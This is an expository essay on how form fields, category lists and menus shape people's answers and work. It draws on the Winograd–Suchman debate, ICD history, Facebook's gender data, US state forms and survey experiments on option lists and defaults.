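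Winograd's main argument was that explicit categories for requests and promises, like standard accounts, make possible forms of large-scale cooperation that could not exist without them. His grandfather had run a small business from his pocket, paying for purchases out of it and putting the money from sales into it. As the business grew, he needed systematic records, partly for himself and partly for the tax authorities. A company with 10,000 employees and thousands of suppliers around the world cannot rely on people knowing each other. If every office kept its accounts in its own way, no two sets would match and nobody could complete a deal. Since large organisations will need some standard procedures in any case, Winograd was concerned with how to impose them appropriately.

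The analogy supports having shared categories more than it supports these particular ones. Firms need a common way to record a sale, but that does not mean colleagues need a common way to record a promise, or that a software company should choose it. Winograd also called Suchman's comparison with a ledger apt, so the two agreed that the program made people accountable but disagreed about whether that was a reason for suspicion.

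Despite the tone of his reply, he conceded that explicit labels suit some settings better than others, that the people whose work they describe must take part in devising them, and that it is dangerous to believe any such description captures everything that matters. In his experience, such systems had worked much better for managing engineering changes at a large manufacturer than for structuring exchanges among researchers at a telecommunications laboratory. His rule of thumb was that people find explicit structure an imposition where they used to communicate freely, and a help where it replaces a jumble of paper forms and inflexible software.

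Winograd had also written about the limits of fixed lists before Suchman's attack. In his 1987 article he imagined a hospital system that records each patient's diet as one choice from a list, such as "no salt" or "diabetic". When doctors start to prescribe low-cholesterol versions, the hospital has to add one for every diet already listed, so two choices become four. A further qualification such as "high potassium" makes it eight. He recommended recording the dimensions of a diet separately, and noted the value of a free-text field. He thought such lists were a frequent reason computer systems fail, because they lock in distinctions that people increasingly have to work around.

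### Who chooses the categories?

Suchman's rejoinder, *Speech Acts and Voices* (1995), answered Winograd and twelve commentaries. She denied opposing categories or standard procedures as such. She objected to some people deciding which categories would improve others, and to designers who presented a manager's view of the office as everyone's. Managers have legitimate concerns, she wrote, but a design that treats those as the only relevant concerns hides other people's.

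One of the commentators, Bill Curtis, held that performance, not politics, would decide the fate of such technologies. Suchman replied that measuring performance requires first settling on objectives, which is a political process. In the invented office, Ruth might count the reports that arrive on time, while Daniel might count the evenings he spends writing them. Both would be measuring how well the program coordinates work, but they could reach opposite conclusions.

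Michael Lynch separated the designers' claim that The Coordinator reveals a structure already present in people's dealings with each other from their claim that it provides a standard to which people can hold each other. The research on conversation counts against the first claim, but the second could hold even if the first is false. Firms benefit from agreeing on when a financial year begins, even though no fact of nature determines the date. This weakens Suchman's argument from the theory of language, since a menu built on a poor theory might still be useful. It also weakens the designers' claim to universality, because other people might reasonably have agreed on a different standard.

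Dave Randall asked where the power of a category comes from. Suchman had mentioned missionaries who banned native names and gave people Christian ones, and Randall wanted to know whether the new categories or the ban had cut later generations off from their past. She answered "both." The same question is worth asking about any menu. The word "Promise" on a screen compels nobody, but an employer who requires staff to use the program and reads the lists of overdue promises may compel them to do a great deal.

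Wanda Orlikowski argued that categories can constrain or enable, and that only empirical study of the categories, their setting and the people involved can establish who gains and who loses. Richard Harper complained that Suchman had missed the chance to make such a study. Suchman accepted that her critique was a reading of texts, but maintained that it is fair to criticize what designers say about their products. She also described herself as "deeply undecided" about how far an object's design structures what people can do with it, a question on which her charge of discipline depends.

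### The Coordinator in use

By the time of this exchange, several organisations had tried the program. The best-documented trial took place at Pacific Bell, a Californian telephone company. *A case study of CSCW in a dispersed organization* (Carasik and Grantham, 1988) describes how a group of employees with different jobs in different places used it. Carasik and Grantham set out to measure how well The Coordinator worked as a communications tool and to evaluate the speech act theory behind it, but achieved only the first aim. To detect changes in how participants thought, they used semantic differential scales, on which people rate something between pairs of opposite adjectives. The ratings supported only one change, a negative one, and participants' comments were far more negative than their ratings. The group was not convinced that the program was worth the effort of learning. Carasik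 and Grantham called for a better interface, more flexible terminology and more support.

De Michelis's *Computer Support for Cooperative Work* (1990), a paper for a consultancy's clients, adds that the trial's 15 participants reacted negatively to the structured use of language and the emphasis on action. Each participant took a four-hour course and then spent at least two hours with a support worker, which made at least six hours of training for an office message program. De Michelis blamed the reaction mainly on the amount of training required, and cited satisfied users elsewhere who agreed. He had developed a prototype for coordinating office work, so he was probably inclined to think that the approach was sound and the way it was introduced was at fault.

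In De Michelis's other example, GRE Personal Financial Management Services installed The Coordinator at 25 sites in Britain and one in Germany, partly so that branch managers could track commission claims. A manager could ask head office for a commission cheque and demand a reply by the next day. The program notified the manager if head office needed more information, and it logged any unexplained delay. Branch staff could use this record to hold head office to account, the reverse of what Suchman feared. But the company also wanted the program to help branch managers carry out company policies, and De Michelis describes the installation's purpose without measuring its results.

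Other users appear to have adopted some of the program's features and ignored others as it suited them, according to reports Suchman cites from Bonnie Johnson and colleagues (1986) and from Christine Bullen and John Bennett's *Groupware in practice* (1990). She suggests that any success The Coordinator had may have come from this adaptability more than from its theory. Winograd and Flores had reported that participants in large software projects found themselves much more productive. Neither claim comes with a count of how many messages carried a meaningful label and how many were used as ordinary mail.

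The complaints at Pacific Bell fit Suchman's view that people would experience the categories as an imposition. But the reports of selective use count against her stronger claim, because workers who ignore a menu are not disciplined by it. These reports count equally against Flores and colleagues, who expected users to acquire a "new common sense" about requests and promises that would stay with them away from the computer. Winograd's rule of thumb fits the evidence best, since commission claims were already a routine with fixed steps and general correspondence at Pacific Bell presumably was not. However, he formulated the rule after years of selling and observing such systems, and nobody in this exchange tested it on cases chosen in advance.

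Experience with one product can refute a sweeping claim, such as that everyone will welcome explicit promises or that every worker will comply, but it cannot show how much of the hostility was due to the menu of acts and how much to an awkward interface, poor support or six hours of training. To separate these causes, researchers would have to give similar offices the same program with and without the menu, and compare what people asked of each other and which promises they kept.

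The origin of the menu is much clearer. Its designers published their belief that organisations run on requests and promises, then built a menu that reflected it. The menu would have reflected that belief even if every user had ignored the options. People who disliked The Coordinator could generally telephone a colleague instead, whereas users of the materials template may have no alternative.

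## Records, code and interviews: where form fields come from

Winograd and Flores published the theory behind their menu. Few people publish the reasoning behind a death certificate or a sign-up page, so researchers have searched archives, queried databases and talked to the staff who maintain the forms. They traced some fields to beliefs about users, and others to compromises between rival experts or the limits of paper and software. They also found fields that nobody could explain.

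### How experts negotiate a list of diseases

Health authorities around the world record causes of death and illness using the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), which the World Health Organization (WHO) maintains. Bowker and Star (1999), in *Sorting Things Out*, traced its history through the archives of the WHO and its predecessors in Geneva. They found overlapping schemes that an overstretched bureaucracy held together through a revision roughly every ten years, rather than experts gradually agreeing on the right list. Some entries are explicit compromises. For example, the tenth edition takes its terms for one group of lymphomas, cancers of the lymphatic system, from a scheme that sought common ground among several classifications. Bowker (1998), in *The Kindness of Strangers*, adds that the current list retains many traces of its administrative past.

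The original ICD had about 200 diseases because the large census sheets then in use had no room for more. The number is therefore not evidence of what nineteenth-century doctors believed about the body.

A complete list would have been unusable. A 1927 manual on simultaneous causes of death contained about 8,300 terms, which could be paired on a certificate in about 34 million ways. Bowker and Star report that full instructions would have filled 61 volumes of 1,000 pages each. Most doctors find the certificate boring and clinically unimportant, and studies of its accuracy show that they have favourite categories. The statistics therefore depend on doctors' habits as well as on the list.

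Some entries do express a belief about the world. Some cultures recognise spirit possession as a cause of death, but the WHO does not. It let officials assign such deaths to the category "non-existent disease" so that they could still complete the record. Officials can therefore code the family's explanation, but under a name that implies it can't be true.

The ICD's residual options, labelled "not elsewhere classified", appear throughout the list but never at the top level. Bowker and Star explain that this spreads uncertainty out so that it does not fall too heavily on one disease or place. If a doctor knows that a patient died of a lung disease but not which one, a residual option under lung disease lets the death still count towards the total for lungs. A single "other" for the whole list would group that death with unexplained fevers and rare poisonings.

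Residual options also show which differences the makers of a list considered worth recording. In *Residual Categories*, Star (2010) describes the standard list of occupations for Australia and New Zealand, which has 77 groups for jobs "not elsewhere classified". An occupation goes into one of these groups if too few people do it. Star points out that this rule makes "Prime Minister" a residual occupation, and that a similar rule for diseases would hide a rare case of bubonic plague. The rule reflects the purpose of counting large groups, not necessarily a belief that prime ministers are unimportant. It fails people with other purposes, such as a health officer who needs to hear about a single case of plague.

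Being left off a list can have advantages. Nursing researchers at the University of Iowa classified 336 things nurses do, because hospital records had largely ignored this work and hospitals included it in the price of the room. "I am not a bed!" one nurse told Bowker and Star. The researchers tested the categories with nurses in the field, so nurses helped to write the list. But once each task is listed, a manager can time it, cost it and assign it to lower-paid staff. The nurses had to decide how much of their work to describe, including whether "humor" belonged on the list.

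### Choosing a race from a menu

In *Cybertypes* (2002), the digital media scholar Lisa Nakamura examined websites that asked users to pick their race from a menu. She argued that if users cannot change the categories or add to them, the menu in effect erases any identity it leaves out. A woman with a Black mother and a Japanese father, for example, would have to leave out one parent's race or choose "other". Nakamura's argument concerns what the menus offer and how that affects people who do not fit, but it does not establish why a particular company chose a short list.

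The history of the United States census suggests that a form can oversimplify for reasons other than ignorance. In October 1997 the federal government directed its agencies to let people choose more than one race. Bowker and Star recount that multiracial people and their families had marched on Washington over the issue, while many African-American and Hispanic civil rights groups opposed the option because they feared losing distinctions that mattered for policy. These groups may have understood that many Americans have mixed ancestry and still preferred a single-choice list because it made discrimination easier to count.

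### The option on the screen and the value in the database

A menu is only the visible part of a field. The program also has to store the answer, may pass it on to others, and can change it on the way. Bivens (2016), in *Programming Violence Under a Progressive Surface*, found such a change at Facebook.

When Facebook launched in 2004, users could choose "male" or "female" on their profile page or leave the field blank. The database therefore needed three values: 1 for female, 2 for male and 0 for undefined. The zero probably reflected no view about gender, since any optional field needs some way to record a blank. Bivens nevertheless considers it important for non-binary users because it gave people who were neither male nor female a place in the database. Facebook later added gender to the sign-up page and required new users to choose one of the two options.

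In February 2014 the company added 56 options to the profile page, such as "agender" and "genderqueer". Bivens's journal article, *The gender binary will not be deprogrammed*, describes this as an increase from 2 options to 58. Anyone who chose one of the new options also had to choose a pronoun. Bivens then used the Graph API Explorer, a Facebook tool for querying its data, to look up the gender of such users. The answer depended on the pronoun:

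| Gender the user chose | Pronoun the user chose | Gender the query returned |
|---|---|---|
| Gender questioning | She | Female |
| Gender questioning | He | Male |
| Gender questioning | They | Nothing |

Bivens concludes that Facebook misgendered these users in its database while appearing to welcome them. The queries establish that a program requesting a user's gender received a different value from the one the user had entered. Carleton University's *Bivens publishes article on coding gender on Facebook* goes a little too far in summarising this as a change only to the surface of the software, since Facebook must have stored the chosen word somewhere to display it on the profile.

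This arrangement let users show their friends their own word for their gender, and Bivens thinks it served advertisers, who wanted gender data in the two categories they were used to buying. She points out that Facebook's 2012 prospectus for investors promoted "authentic identity" as central to the service. Yet non-binary people had to give a false answer on the sign-up page to join, and the terms of service prohibited false personal information.

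The evidence for this motive is indirect, and compatibility may explain part of the result. Outside developers had written programs that expected "male", "female" or a blank, and a new value could have broken them. In a related article, Bivens and Oliver Haimson cite an interview in which Facebook gave a similar reason for not changing the sign-up page. The two explanations overlap because advertisers' systems were among those Facebook did not want to disrupt. Bivens also connects the practice to violence against transgender people, but database queries cannot test that connection.

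Carleton University's *Bivens publishes two articles* introduces an article by Bivens and Haimson on ten popular social media platforms. In 2015 they went through each platform twice, first as a new user opening an account and then as an advertiser placing an ad. Three of the platforms belonged to Google and shared a sign-up page, which left eight pages to compare. Five of these included a gender field, but all ten platforms let advertisers target users by gender. Twitter and LinkedIn never asked users for their gender but inferred it, Twitter from signals such as the accounts a person followed and LinkedIn from names or pictures. A study of only the sign-up pages would have missed that these two companies classified their users by gender.

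The same gap could occur in the materials template. Suppose a user picks "other" as the material class, and the program changes this to "metal alloy" because the model cannot run without a class. The screen still displays "other", but the model designs an alloy. To find out what such a menu conveys, a researcher has to read both the list the user sees and the request the model receives.

### Why state forms include the questions they do

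Archives and databases rarely record what the makers of a form were thinking, so Ari Waldman, an American law professor, asked them for *Opening the Gender Box* (2024), his study of the questions about sex and gender on US state forms. He sent 138 public records requests to the health, labour and motor vehicle departments of 45 states and the District of Columbia, and 24 departments in 12 states supplied documents. He also interviewed 76 civil servants who designed, used or updated such forms, 44 by telephone and the rest by email, and asked them about particular forms from their own departments.

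Prejudice explained little of what officials said in the interviews. Three officials were hostile to outside experts, and one of them dismissed the subject as "woke stuff". Far more saw no need for expertise because they thought sex was obvious. An official in Ohio was confused that anyone would ask about updating the question. Nearly all the staff who had consulted transgender and non-binary people worked in divisions that reported HIV and other sexually transmitted infections. Their forms tended to offer more options, or separate questions about sex at birth and current gender identity.

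Whether officials could act on their views depended on how their department worked and on their colleagues. In North Dakota, a physician who wanted more inclusive disease forms asked how to change them, was told to just do it, and helped redesign at least four. In New York's labour department, a change goes to a committee and then through several rounds of review, which can take months. A new administrator in Tennessee thought it odd that X-ray technicians had to state their sex to get a licence, until more experienced staff explained the need for background checks and the custom of the office. Another Tennessee official visited health departments in neighbouring states in 2018 and was then able to add "Other" to the state's hepatitis forms.

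Many options came from outside the department. The federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) supplies sample forms that many states copy. Its HIV form includes a range of gender identities, while its form for an inflammatory syndrome linked to COVID offers only "male" and "female". A state that adopts both will appear to hold two views of gender because it copied forms from two CDC teams. A consultant in Washington State explained that federal statistics code male as 1 and female as 2, so the department tries to include "Other", which only requires adding a code of 3.

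Requirements also pass from one office to another. In Wisconsin, people training to carry out breath tests must state on their application whether they are male or female. The training office needs this to create a Wisconsin driving licence number for students from other states, not for the breath tests themselves. The licensing division accepts only those two answers.

Software can make such a limit very hard to remove. Utah signed a $187 million contract for a new computer system for Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. While revising their paper forms to match it, staff discussed changing the gender question, but the discussion ended quickly because the system allowed only two options. Officials in Wyoming gave the same reason for their Medicaid forms.

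Sometimes officials don't know why a form asks for certain information. The South Carolina official who answered Waldman's questions about a form for reporting serious injuries at camp swimming pools had "no idea why" it included gender or age. He assumed that both questions were on the original form and that nobody had reconsidered them since. Ten other civil servants gave Waldman similar answers about their own forms. An employee of New Jersey's motor vehicle department said that staff simply reuse the old forms and change the date.

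Interviews like these are better evidence of why a field persists than of why somebody first added it. Most of the original designers had left, and their successors could only guess at the reasons. Interviewees may also prefer to blame a computer system or a federal agency rather than defend an opinion to a law professor. Waldman's documents and the named contract make the technical explanations more credible, but they do not show what the people who specified the software believed.

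### Does every field express a belief?

The phrase "designers' assumptions" describes only some of these cases. It fits the officials who found sex too obvious to discuss and the entry for "non-existent disease", but not the limit of 200 diseases, which came from the number of lines on a census sheet rather than from a belief about how many ways people could die.

Utah is a harder case because the staff who maintained the form considered changing it and could not, so its two options are not evidence of what they believed. Perhaps someone at the software company thought two were enough. *When Binary Code Won't Accommodate Nonbinary People*, an article from New America, a US think tank, describes how easily a programmer can create such a limit. A programmer who sets up a database must declare what type of value each field will hold. If the programmer declares gender as a Boolean, a type that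 is either true or false, the field cannot hold a third answer. The programmer may have believed that everyone is male or female, or may have copied the line from an older system.

A defender of the phrase can reply that organisations tolerate some limits and not others. No state would buy a benefits system that could record only two levels of income. If a state bought one with only two values in its gender field, the people in charge presumably did not think the people it excluded mattered enough to delay the contract. This is close to Winner's point about neglect and inaccessible buildings.

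The reply is persuasive where someone noticed the limit, or should have, and had the power to remove it. But it changes the claim, because the two options now express a judgement about whose problems deserve money rather than a belief about who the users are. The reply also proves little about the swimming-pool form, whose questions take almost no effort to keep. The fact that they remain is evidence only that nobody reviewed them. If every remaining field counted as an assumption, the claim that menus reflect assumptions could never turn out to be false.

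A form with two options looks the same whether a hostile official insisted on them or the database could hold no others, but the remedies differ. Training might change the official's mind, while a database limit requires new software. Similarly, the three goals in the materials template may owe more to the available data than to any view of users. The cause can't be determined from the list alone, so a claim that it reflects its designers' assumptions needs evidence for each option from records or from the people involved.

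### Free text and the cost of counting

In *The Argument for Free-Form Input*, Emily Horsman (2015) argues that forms should ask about identity with a text box instead of a list, mainly because designers will never think of everyone. A text box works for people the designers did not imagine, and nobody has to lie to get past it. She rejects adding "Other" to a list because it divides users into normal people and the rest. She also wants designers to ask for less. For example, a website that needs to know how to address someone can ask for a pronoun and leave gender out. User studies such as *Revisiting Gendered Web Forms* (Scheuerman, Jiang and colleagues, 2021) examine how people respond to different gender fields.

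Google+ introduced a free-text gender field ten months after Facebook introduced its list of 56 gender options. Facebook added one in February 2015, at least for users of American English. Both still required a pronoun.

The main drawback of free text is that somebody has to sort the answers before anyone can count them. Suppose 1,000 patients fill in an empty gender box, and 940 write some version of "female" or "male", including "F", "woman" and a few misspellings. A clerk can merge those in an afternoon. Twelve of the other 60 write "trans woman". The clerk could count them as women, as a separate group or under "other". A separate group might be best for a study of discrimination, while a cervical screening programme needs to know about anatomy, which none of these words reliably indicates. In every case, the clerk sorts the answers into a list of categories that the patients never see.

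Horsman thinks software can probably normalise free text, meaning convert it into standard categories. If the answers are too varied for that, she suggests, perhaps nobody should have normalised them. This is reasonable for a social network, which can display whatever people type, but less convincing for a health department that must find out whether an infection is spreading faster in one group than another. Comparing places is harder still, because two clerks may sort the same words differently. The ICD exists largely to prevent this, which is why its users accept a list that fits few deaths perfectly.

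Her better safeguard is to keep the original words alongside any category and to let users correct or remove what the software adds. A later researcher who disagrees with the clerk could then sort the answers again. But detailed answers can expose people. In a small town, an unusual entry may identify the person who wrote it, and both Bivens and Waldman warn that more detailed data on gender can increase surveillance of people who already face discrimination. Horsman would let people leave the box blank, which protects those who realise the risk.

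Designers may leave a field blank for reasons other than wanting to include everyone. One of the forms Waldman examined, for reporting tuberculosis, has a blank space for gender with no instructions. An administrator explained that doctors return fewer long forms, so the department left the space blank to let them fill it in quickly.

Many forms combine the two methods by offering a list with "other" and a space to explain. Maintainers of the list can then read the explanations and add an entry when the same answer keeps appearing. This also guards against a problem Star mentions, where so many answers collect in one residual option that the data become useless. But if the maintainers add only common answers, rare ones will stay under "other" however much they matter, like the prime minister in the list of occupations.

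## Experiments: what a list of options does to answers

Experiments can show whether a form field changes people's answers, which the field's history cannot. When researchers randomly assign people different versions of a list, a difference in answers too large to be luck must come from the list. Pollsters, psychologists and economists have run many such experiments on votes, pensions, general knowledge and people's descriptions of themselves. Their subjects were mostly answering questions, not setting tasks for a machine, so the results apply to a task template only as far as choosing an answer resembles choosing a request.

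### The same question with and without a list

After the US presidential election of 2008, pollsters asked voters which one issue had mattered most in deciding how they voted. As Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions* recounts, some people answered in their own words. Others heard five issues in random order and could still volunteer a different one. Of those offered the list, 58 per cent chose the economy and 8 per cent named something that was not on it. Of those who answered unprompted, 35 per cent named the economy and 43 per cent gave an answer that the list did not contain. The figures per 1,000 voters are:

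| Answer | Five issues listed | Own words | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The economy | 580 | 350 | +230 |
| Something not on the list | 80 | 430 | −350 |
| One of the other four issues, or no answer | 340 | 220 | +120 |

The last row is what remains after subtracting the other two. The columns describe different people, so the table shows the net effect of the list but not how any one person's answer would change. With a list, 350 fewer people in every 1,000 gave an answer that wasn't on it, and 230 more named the economy.

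Most people kept to the five issues they had heard, even though the interviewers would have accepted a different one. The materials template doesn't let users type their own goal, so the remaining 80 would have had to pick a listed goal or give up.

The test does not show that only 35 per cent of voters cared most about the economy and that the list inflated the figure. Someone who lost a job that autumn may have answered "my mortgage" or "change", and recognised "the economy" as a better name for it only on hearing it read out. Someone else may have picked it because it sounded like a sensible answer. Both would raise the figure from 35 to 58, and the poll had no third measurement to tell them apart.

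Answers in people's own words can also misrepresent their motives. Haaland, Roth and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Economic Behavior Using Open-Ended Survey Data*, point out that a list draws attention to whatever is on it, which an open question avoids. But they also discuss an old objection that people asked for their reasons often make up a plausible story afterwards. They think people can often describe the essentials of how they decided, and that even a rationalisation shows how someone interprets their own behaviour. Geer (1991), in *Do Open-Ended Questions Measure "Salient" Issues?*, concluded from an experiment that, on balance, open answers do reflect what matters to the people giving them. This is some reason to prefer the right-hand column as a measure of what voters had on their minds, though they might still have accepted the economy as an answer if someone had suggested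 it.

### Short lists and missing options

Howard Schuman and Jacqueline Scott (1987), in *Problems in the Use of Survey Questions to Measure Public Opinion*, tested a deliberately bad list of options. They asked Americans to name the most important problem facing the country. In the group that answered freely, only 2.4 per cent mentioned the energy shortage, the quality of public schools, legalised abortion or pollution. They offered the other group those four problems and told them they could name a different one if they preferred, but 60 per cent picked one of the four.

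Schuman and Stanley Presser had earlier published a long series of such comparisons in *Questions and Answers in Attitude Surveys* (1981). When they added an explicit middle position, such as keeping things as they are, to a question with two sides, the share choosing it typically rose by 10 to 20 percentage points, while the balance between the two sides hardly changed. They also asked about laws so obscure that almost nobody could have had a view. About three people in ten gave an opinion anyway, compared with about one in ten when the question offered "no opinion" as an answer.

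A list without an entry for uncertainty can make an unsure person appear to have a preference. The materials template has a "no constraint" setting but no "not sure" setting. A user who has never thought about supply chains must still leave the row in one of its three settings, and the request log will record that setting as a choice.

Residual options, such as "other", help less than they seem to. In *Fault Trees*, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein (1978) gave people a diagram of the reasons why a car might fail to start and asked how often each was the cause. People who saw the full diagram assigned about 8 per cent of failures to "all other problems". Another group saw the diagram with several major causes removed. Failures due to those causes now belonged under "all other problems", so its share should have risen to about 47 per cent, but it rose only to 14 per cent.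 Professional mechanics also failed to notice how much was missing.

The car experiment suggests that people do not think of what a list has left out, even when they know the subject well. So if few users pick "other", a menu's designers may be wrong to infer that the list covers nearly everything.

### How the options are grouped and ordered

A designer can also change answers by rewording an option, without adding or removing any. According to Pew Research Center, pollsters in January 2002 asked half of a sample whether domestic policy or foreign policy was the more important focus for President Bush, and 34 per cent chose foreign policy. For the other half, they replaced "foreign policy" with "the war on terrorism", and 52 per cent chose that. The war on terrorism attracted more support than foreign policy, even though it was only one part of it. A specific option brings to mind reasons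 that a broad one does not.

Psychologists use the term *partition dependence* for a related effect, in which people's choices depend on how the options are grouped. In *How Subjective Grouping of Options Influences Choice and Allocation* (2005), Craig Fox, Rebecca Ratner and Daniel Lieb argue that people who have to spread money or choices over several options lean towards an equal share for each group they see, then adjust too little for their own preferences.

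Suppose a laboratory has 15 trial runs to divide among the template's material classes. If the list is "oxide", "nitride" and "metal alloy", an equal division gives metals 5 runs. If the designer replaces "metal alloy" with "steel", "aluminium alloy" and "titanium alloy", an equal division gives each of the five entries 3 runs, so metals get 9, even though the laboratory's interest in metals has not changed. Real users would not divide the runs exactly equally, but if partition dependence applies to them, metals would still get more runs when their category is split.

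The order of options also affects answers, at least in opinion polls. According to Pew Research Center, people who hear a list over the telephone tend to choose later items, while people who read one tend to choose items near the top. Pew therefore shuffles many of its lists so that the same option doesn't benefit every time, though each person can still be drawn towards the top or bottom.

Holtzman and Saperstein (2026), in *Formatting the two-step gender measure*, found no such effect in questions about sex and gender. They surveyed 2,402 American adults who had previously identified as lesbian, gay, bisexual or transgender, and 1,491 from the general population. Each person saw the options in alphabetical order, from most common to rarest, from rarest to most common, or in random order. The order made no measurable difference to the genders people reported, how many wrote in their own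 term, or how many had to correct a mistake. For example, between 4 and 5 per cent of the first sample chose "Transgender" under each of the four orders.

The likely reason for the difference is that people know their gender before they read the question, whereas many work out their view of the main national problem while answering. Consistent with this, Pew recommends four or five options at most for opinion questions, but its standard question on religion offers more than twelve, and most people have no trouble because they expect to find their own. Similarly, the list of options in the materials template will probably influence a newcomer who wants "something useful for batteries" more than a chemist who already knows they need a band gap of 1.5 electronvolts.

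### How much people seem to know

Lists affect measurements of knowledge as well as opinion. People usually score higher on survey questions about politics when they can pick an answer than when they have to supply one, and a common explanation is that recognising a name is easier than recalling it. But the difference depends on the list. In March 2017, 1,961 American adults answered questions about the Supreme Court and the Senate, including who the chief justice was. Whether they saw a blank box, three possible answers or five was random, as was whether the wrong answers were tempting. For the chief justice, the tempting wrong answers included two former chief justices, while the less tempting ones were people hardly anyone would have recognised.

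Offering five options instead of three lowered the share of correct answers by 12 percentage points, and using tempting wrong answers instead of ones that were easy to rule out lowered it by 24. Compared with a blank box, three options with easy wrong answers raised the correct share by 35 points, but five with tempting ones raised it by only 6. A pollster could have reported that an average of 39 per cent or 68 per cent of people knew the answers, depending on the options offered.

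The gap between an open and a closed question therefore depends on which options the list contains, so researchers can't measure it once and then subtract it. In a task menu, a user who picks "bulk modulus" from three goals may have ruled out the other two without knowing what a bulk modulus is, so a valid request is weak evidence that the user understood it.

### Defaults

A default can affect people who never read the menu. In *Do Defaults Save Lives?* (2003), Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein asked 161 people online whether they would be organ donors. When the form listed people as non-donors unless they changed it, 42 per cent agreed to donate. When being a donor was the default, 82 per cent remained donors. A third group had to choose with nothing preselected, and 79 per cent agreed, which suggests that many people in the first group would have agreed if they had been made to decide.

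These were hypothetical choices, but Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea (2001) reported an equally large effect with real money in *The Power of Suggestion*. An American company began enrolling new employees in its pension plan automatically, with the option to leave. Participation was 86 per cent, compared with 49 per cent among employees with similar tenure who had been hired when joining required a form.

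Jon Jachimowicz, Shannon Duncan and colleagues pooled 58 experiments on defaults, with 73,675 participants, in *When and Why Defaults Influence Decisions* (2019). The average effect was 0.68 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83). On a common conversion for yes-or-no choices, this means that if 40 people in 100 would select an option themselves, about 70 would end up with it if it were the default. Results varied widely, and some defaults had no effect or backfired. Defaults worked better when people took them as a recommendation or felt that they already had the preselected option.

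That average may be too high because of *publication bias*. Researchers and journals are more likely to publish an experiment that found an effect than one that found nothing. The argument became heated over a wider analysis, *The Effectiveness of Nudging* (2022), in which Stephanie Mertens, Mario Herberz and colleagues pooled more than 400 results on "nudges". Nudges, which include defaults, change how a choice is presented without changing the options or their prices. The average effect was 0.43 standard deviations, with moderate signs of publication bias.

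Maximilian Maier, František Bartoš and colleagues replied the same year with *No Evidence for Nudging After Adjusting for Publication Bias*. Using statistical models, they estimated that the average effect would be 0.04 if the missing null results had been published. By the conversion above, that would raise the number from 40 people in 100 to about 42. Their figure covers every kind of nudge, including reminders and information labels. They judged the evidence inconclusive for changes to the structure of a choice, the group that contains defaults.

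In *RCTs to Scale* (2022), Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos avoided the problem of missing results by obtaining all the trials that two large American nudge units had run, published or not. The average nudge raised take-up by 8.7 percentage points in academic journals and by 1.4 points in the units' trials. DellaVigna and Linos attribute most of the gap to selective publication. This is strong evidence of bias in the literature on nudges, but it provides little information about defaults, because the units hardly ever tested them.

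The figure of 0.68 is probably an overestimate, though we don't know by how much. The pension result does not depend on it, and a rise from 49 to 86 per cent in one company's records is large. But we can't predict from either result what preselecting "low supply-chain risk" would do in a materials laboratory. Users who know what they need may simply change the setting, while newcomers may take it as expert advice. The interface's designers could find out fairly easily by leaving the row blank for a random half of users and comparing the two groups' requests.

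### When the list leaves out the person answering

Most of the experiments so far measured which option people chose. A list can also affect people when none of its options fit them, and researchers have studied this mainly with questions about race and gender.

Townsend, Markus and Bergsieker (2009), in *My Choice, Your Categories*, first asked 59 mixed-race students to describe a situation where their background had caused tension. Almost a quarter mentioned forms that allowed only one race, and only remarks about appearance came up more often. The researchers then recruited other mixed-race students for an online study of "identity and attitudes", without telling them they had been invited because of their background. Those born in odd months had to choose one race at the start and those born in even months could choose several, but everything else was the same.

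Among the 50 students in the analysis, those who had to choose one race differed on several later measures:

| Measure | One race only | Several allowed | Gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood of becoming capable and respected (1–7) | 4.47 | 5.04 | about 0.7 |
| Confidence in their own performance (1–7) | 2.93 | 3.61 | about 0.8 |
| Words about achievement found in a puzzle | 2.23 | 2.95 | about 0.6 |

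They were also more likely to say afterwards that they considered themselves mixed but experienced the world as a member of one group. The form did not measurably affect their positive or negative mood, their confidence about their looks or social standing, or the total number of words they found.

These are large gaps for one tick box, and the small sample is a reason to doubt their size. With some 25 people in each group, a gap had to reach nearly 0.6 standard deviations to pass the usual test of significance, so a smaller true effect would either have been missed or have looked larger than it was. Four of the ten comparisons passed, which is more than luck would normally produce, though some of the measures overlap. Townsend and colleagues call for a replication, because their measures of motivation were fairly new and none of their participants had a Black parent. An examination board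 needs less certainty to follow their practical advice, which is to ask about race after the test instead of before if it must ask.

In *Devaluation by Omission* (2024), Sean Fath and Devon Proudfoot ran six experiments with 2,964 adults who either belonged to a gender minority or supported the Liberal Democrats, a smaller British party. They varied whether a form listed the participant's own group. According to Catt (2024), in *Missing identity options on forms can prompt anger, reduce belonging*, an account from their university, people whose group was missing reported more anger, expected to belong less, and identified more strongly with that group. The results for party supporters suggest that the reaction is not limited to gender. Catt gives the direction of these effects but not their size, and ratings on a seven-point scale do not show whether anyone would withdraw a job application.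 In practice, eight of the ten largest employers based in the United States offered only "male" and "female" on their application forms, and the other two did not ask.

Scheuerman and colleagues did ask whether people would walk away. Their 350 participants, 212 of them non-binary, imagined that they were registering at a doctor's office, on a social media site or on a dating app. Chance decided which. Everyone then saw five versions of a gender question and said whether they would complete each one to get access. Among non-binary participants, the following shares would have refused:

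| Version of the question | Doctor | Social media | Dating app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male or female | 21% | 51% | 78% |
| Male, female or other | 0% | 15% | 45% |
| Male, female or "something else", with a text box | 3% | 18% | 28% |
| Seven boxes, tick any that apply | 2% | 10% | 10% |
| Text box only | 6% | 10% | 9% |

For the dating app, replacing the two options with a text box cut refusals from 64 of the 82 people to 7. Most participants who were not non-binary would have completed any version, but they too most often ranked "male or female" worst.

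Whether participants refused to complete a form depended on the setting as well as the options. At the doctor's office, 50 of the 63 non-binary participants would have completed the form with two options, although neither described them. One participant said they would lie about their gender on social media if they really wanted access. A clinic that looked only at its completed forms would not notice that the options didn't fit those 50 people. The same problem would be hidden if a menu were the only way to reach an AI system, because people who need the system will pick something and their requests will look normal in the log.

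The situations were imagined, and Scheuerman and colleagues recruited partly through online groups for transgender people, whose members may feel more strongly about such forms than others do. The real refusal rate at a dating app would probably be below 78 per cent. The difference between the three settings is more reliable, because participants were randomly assigned to them.

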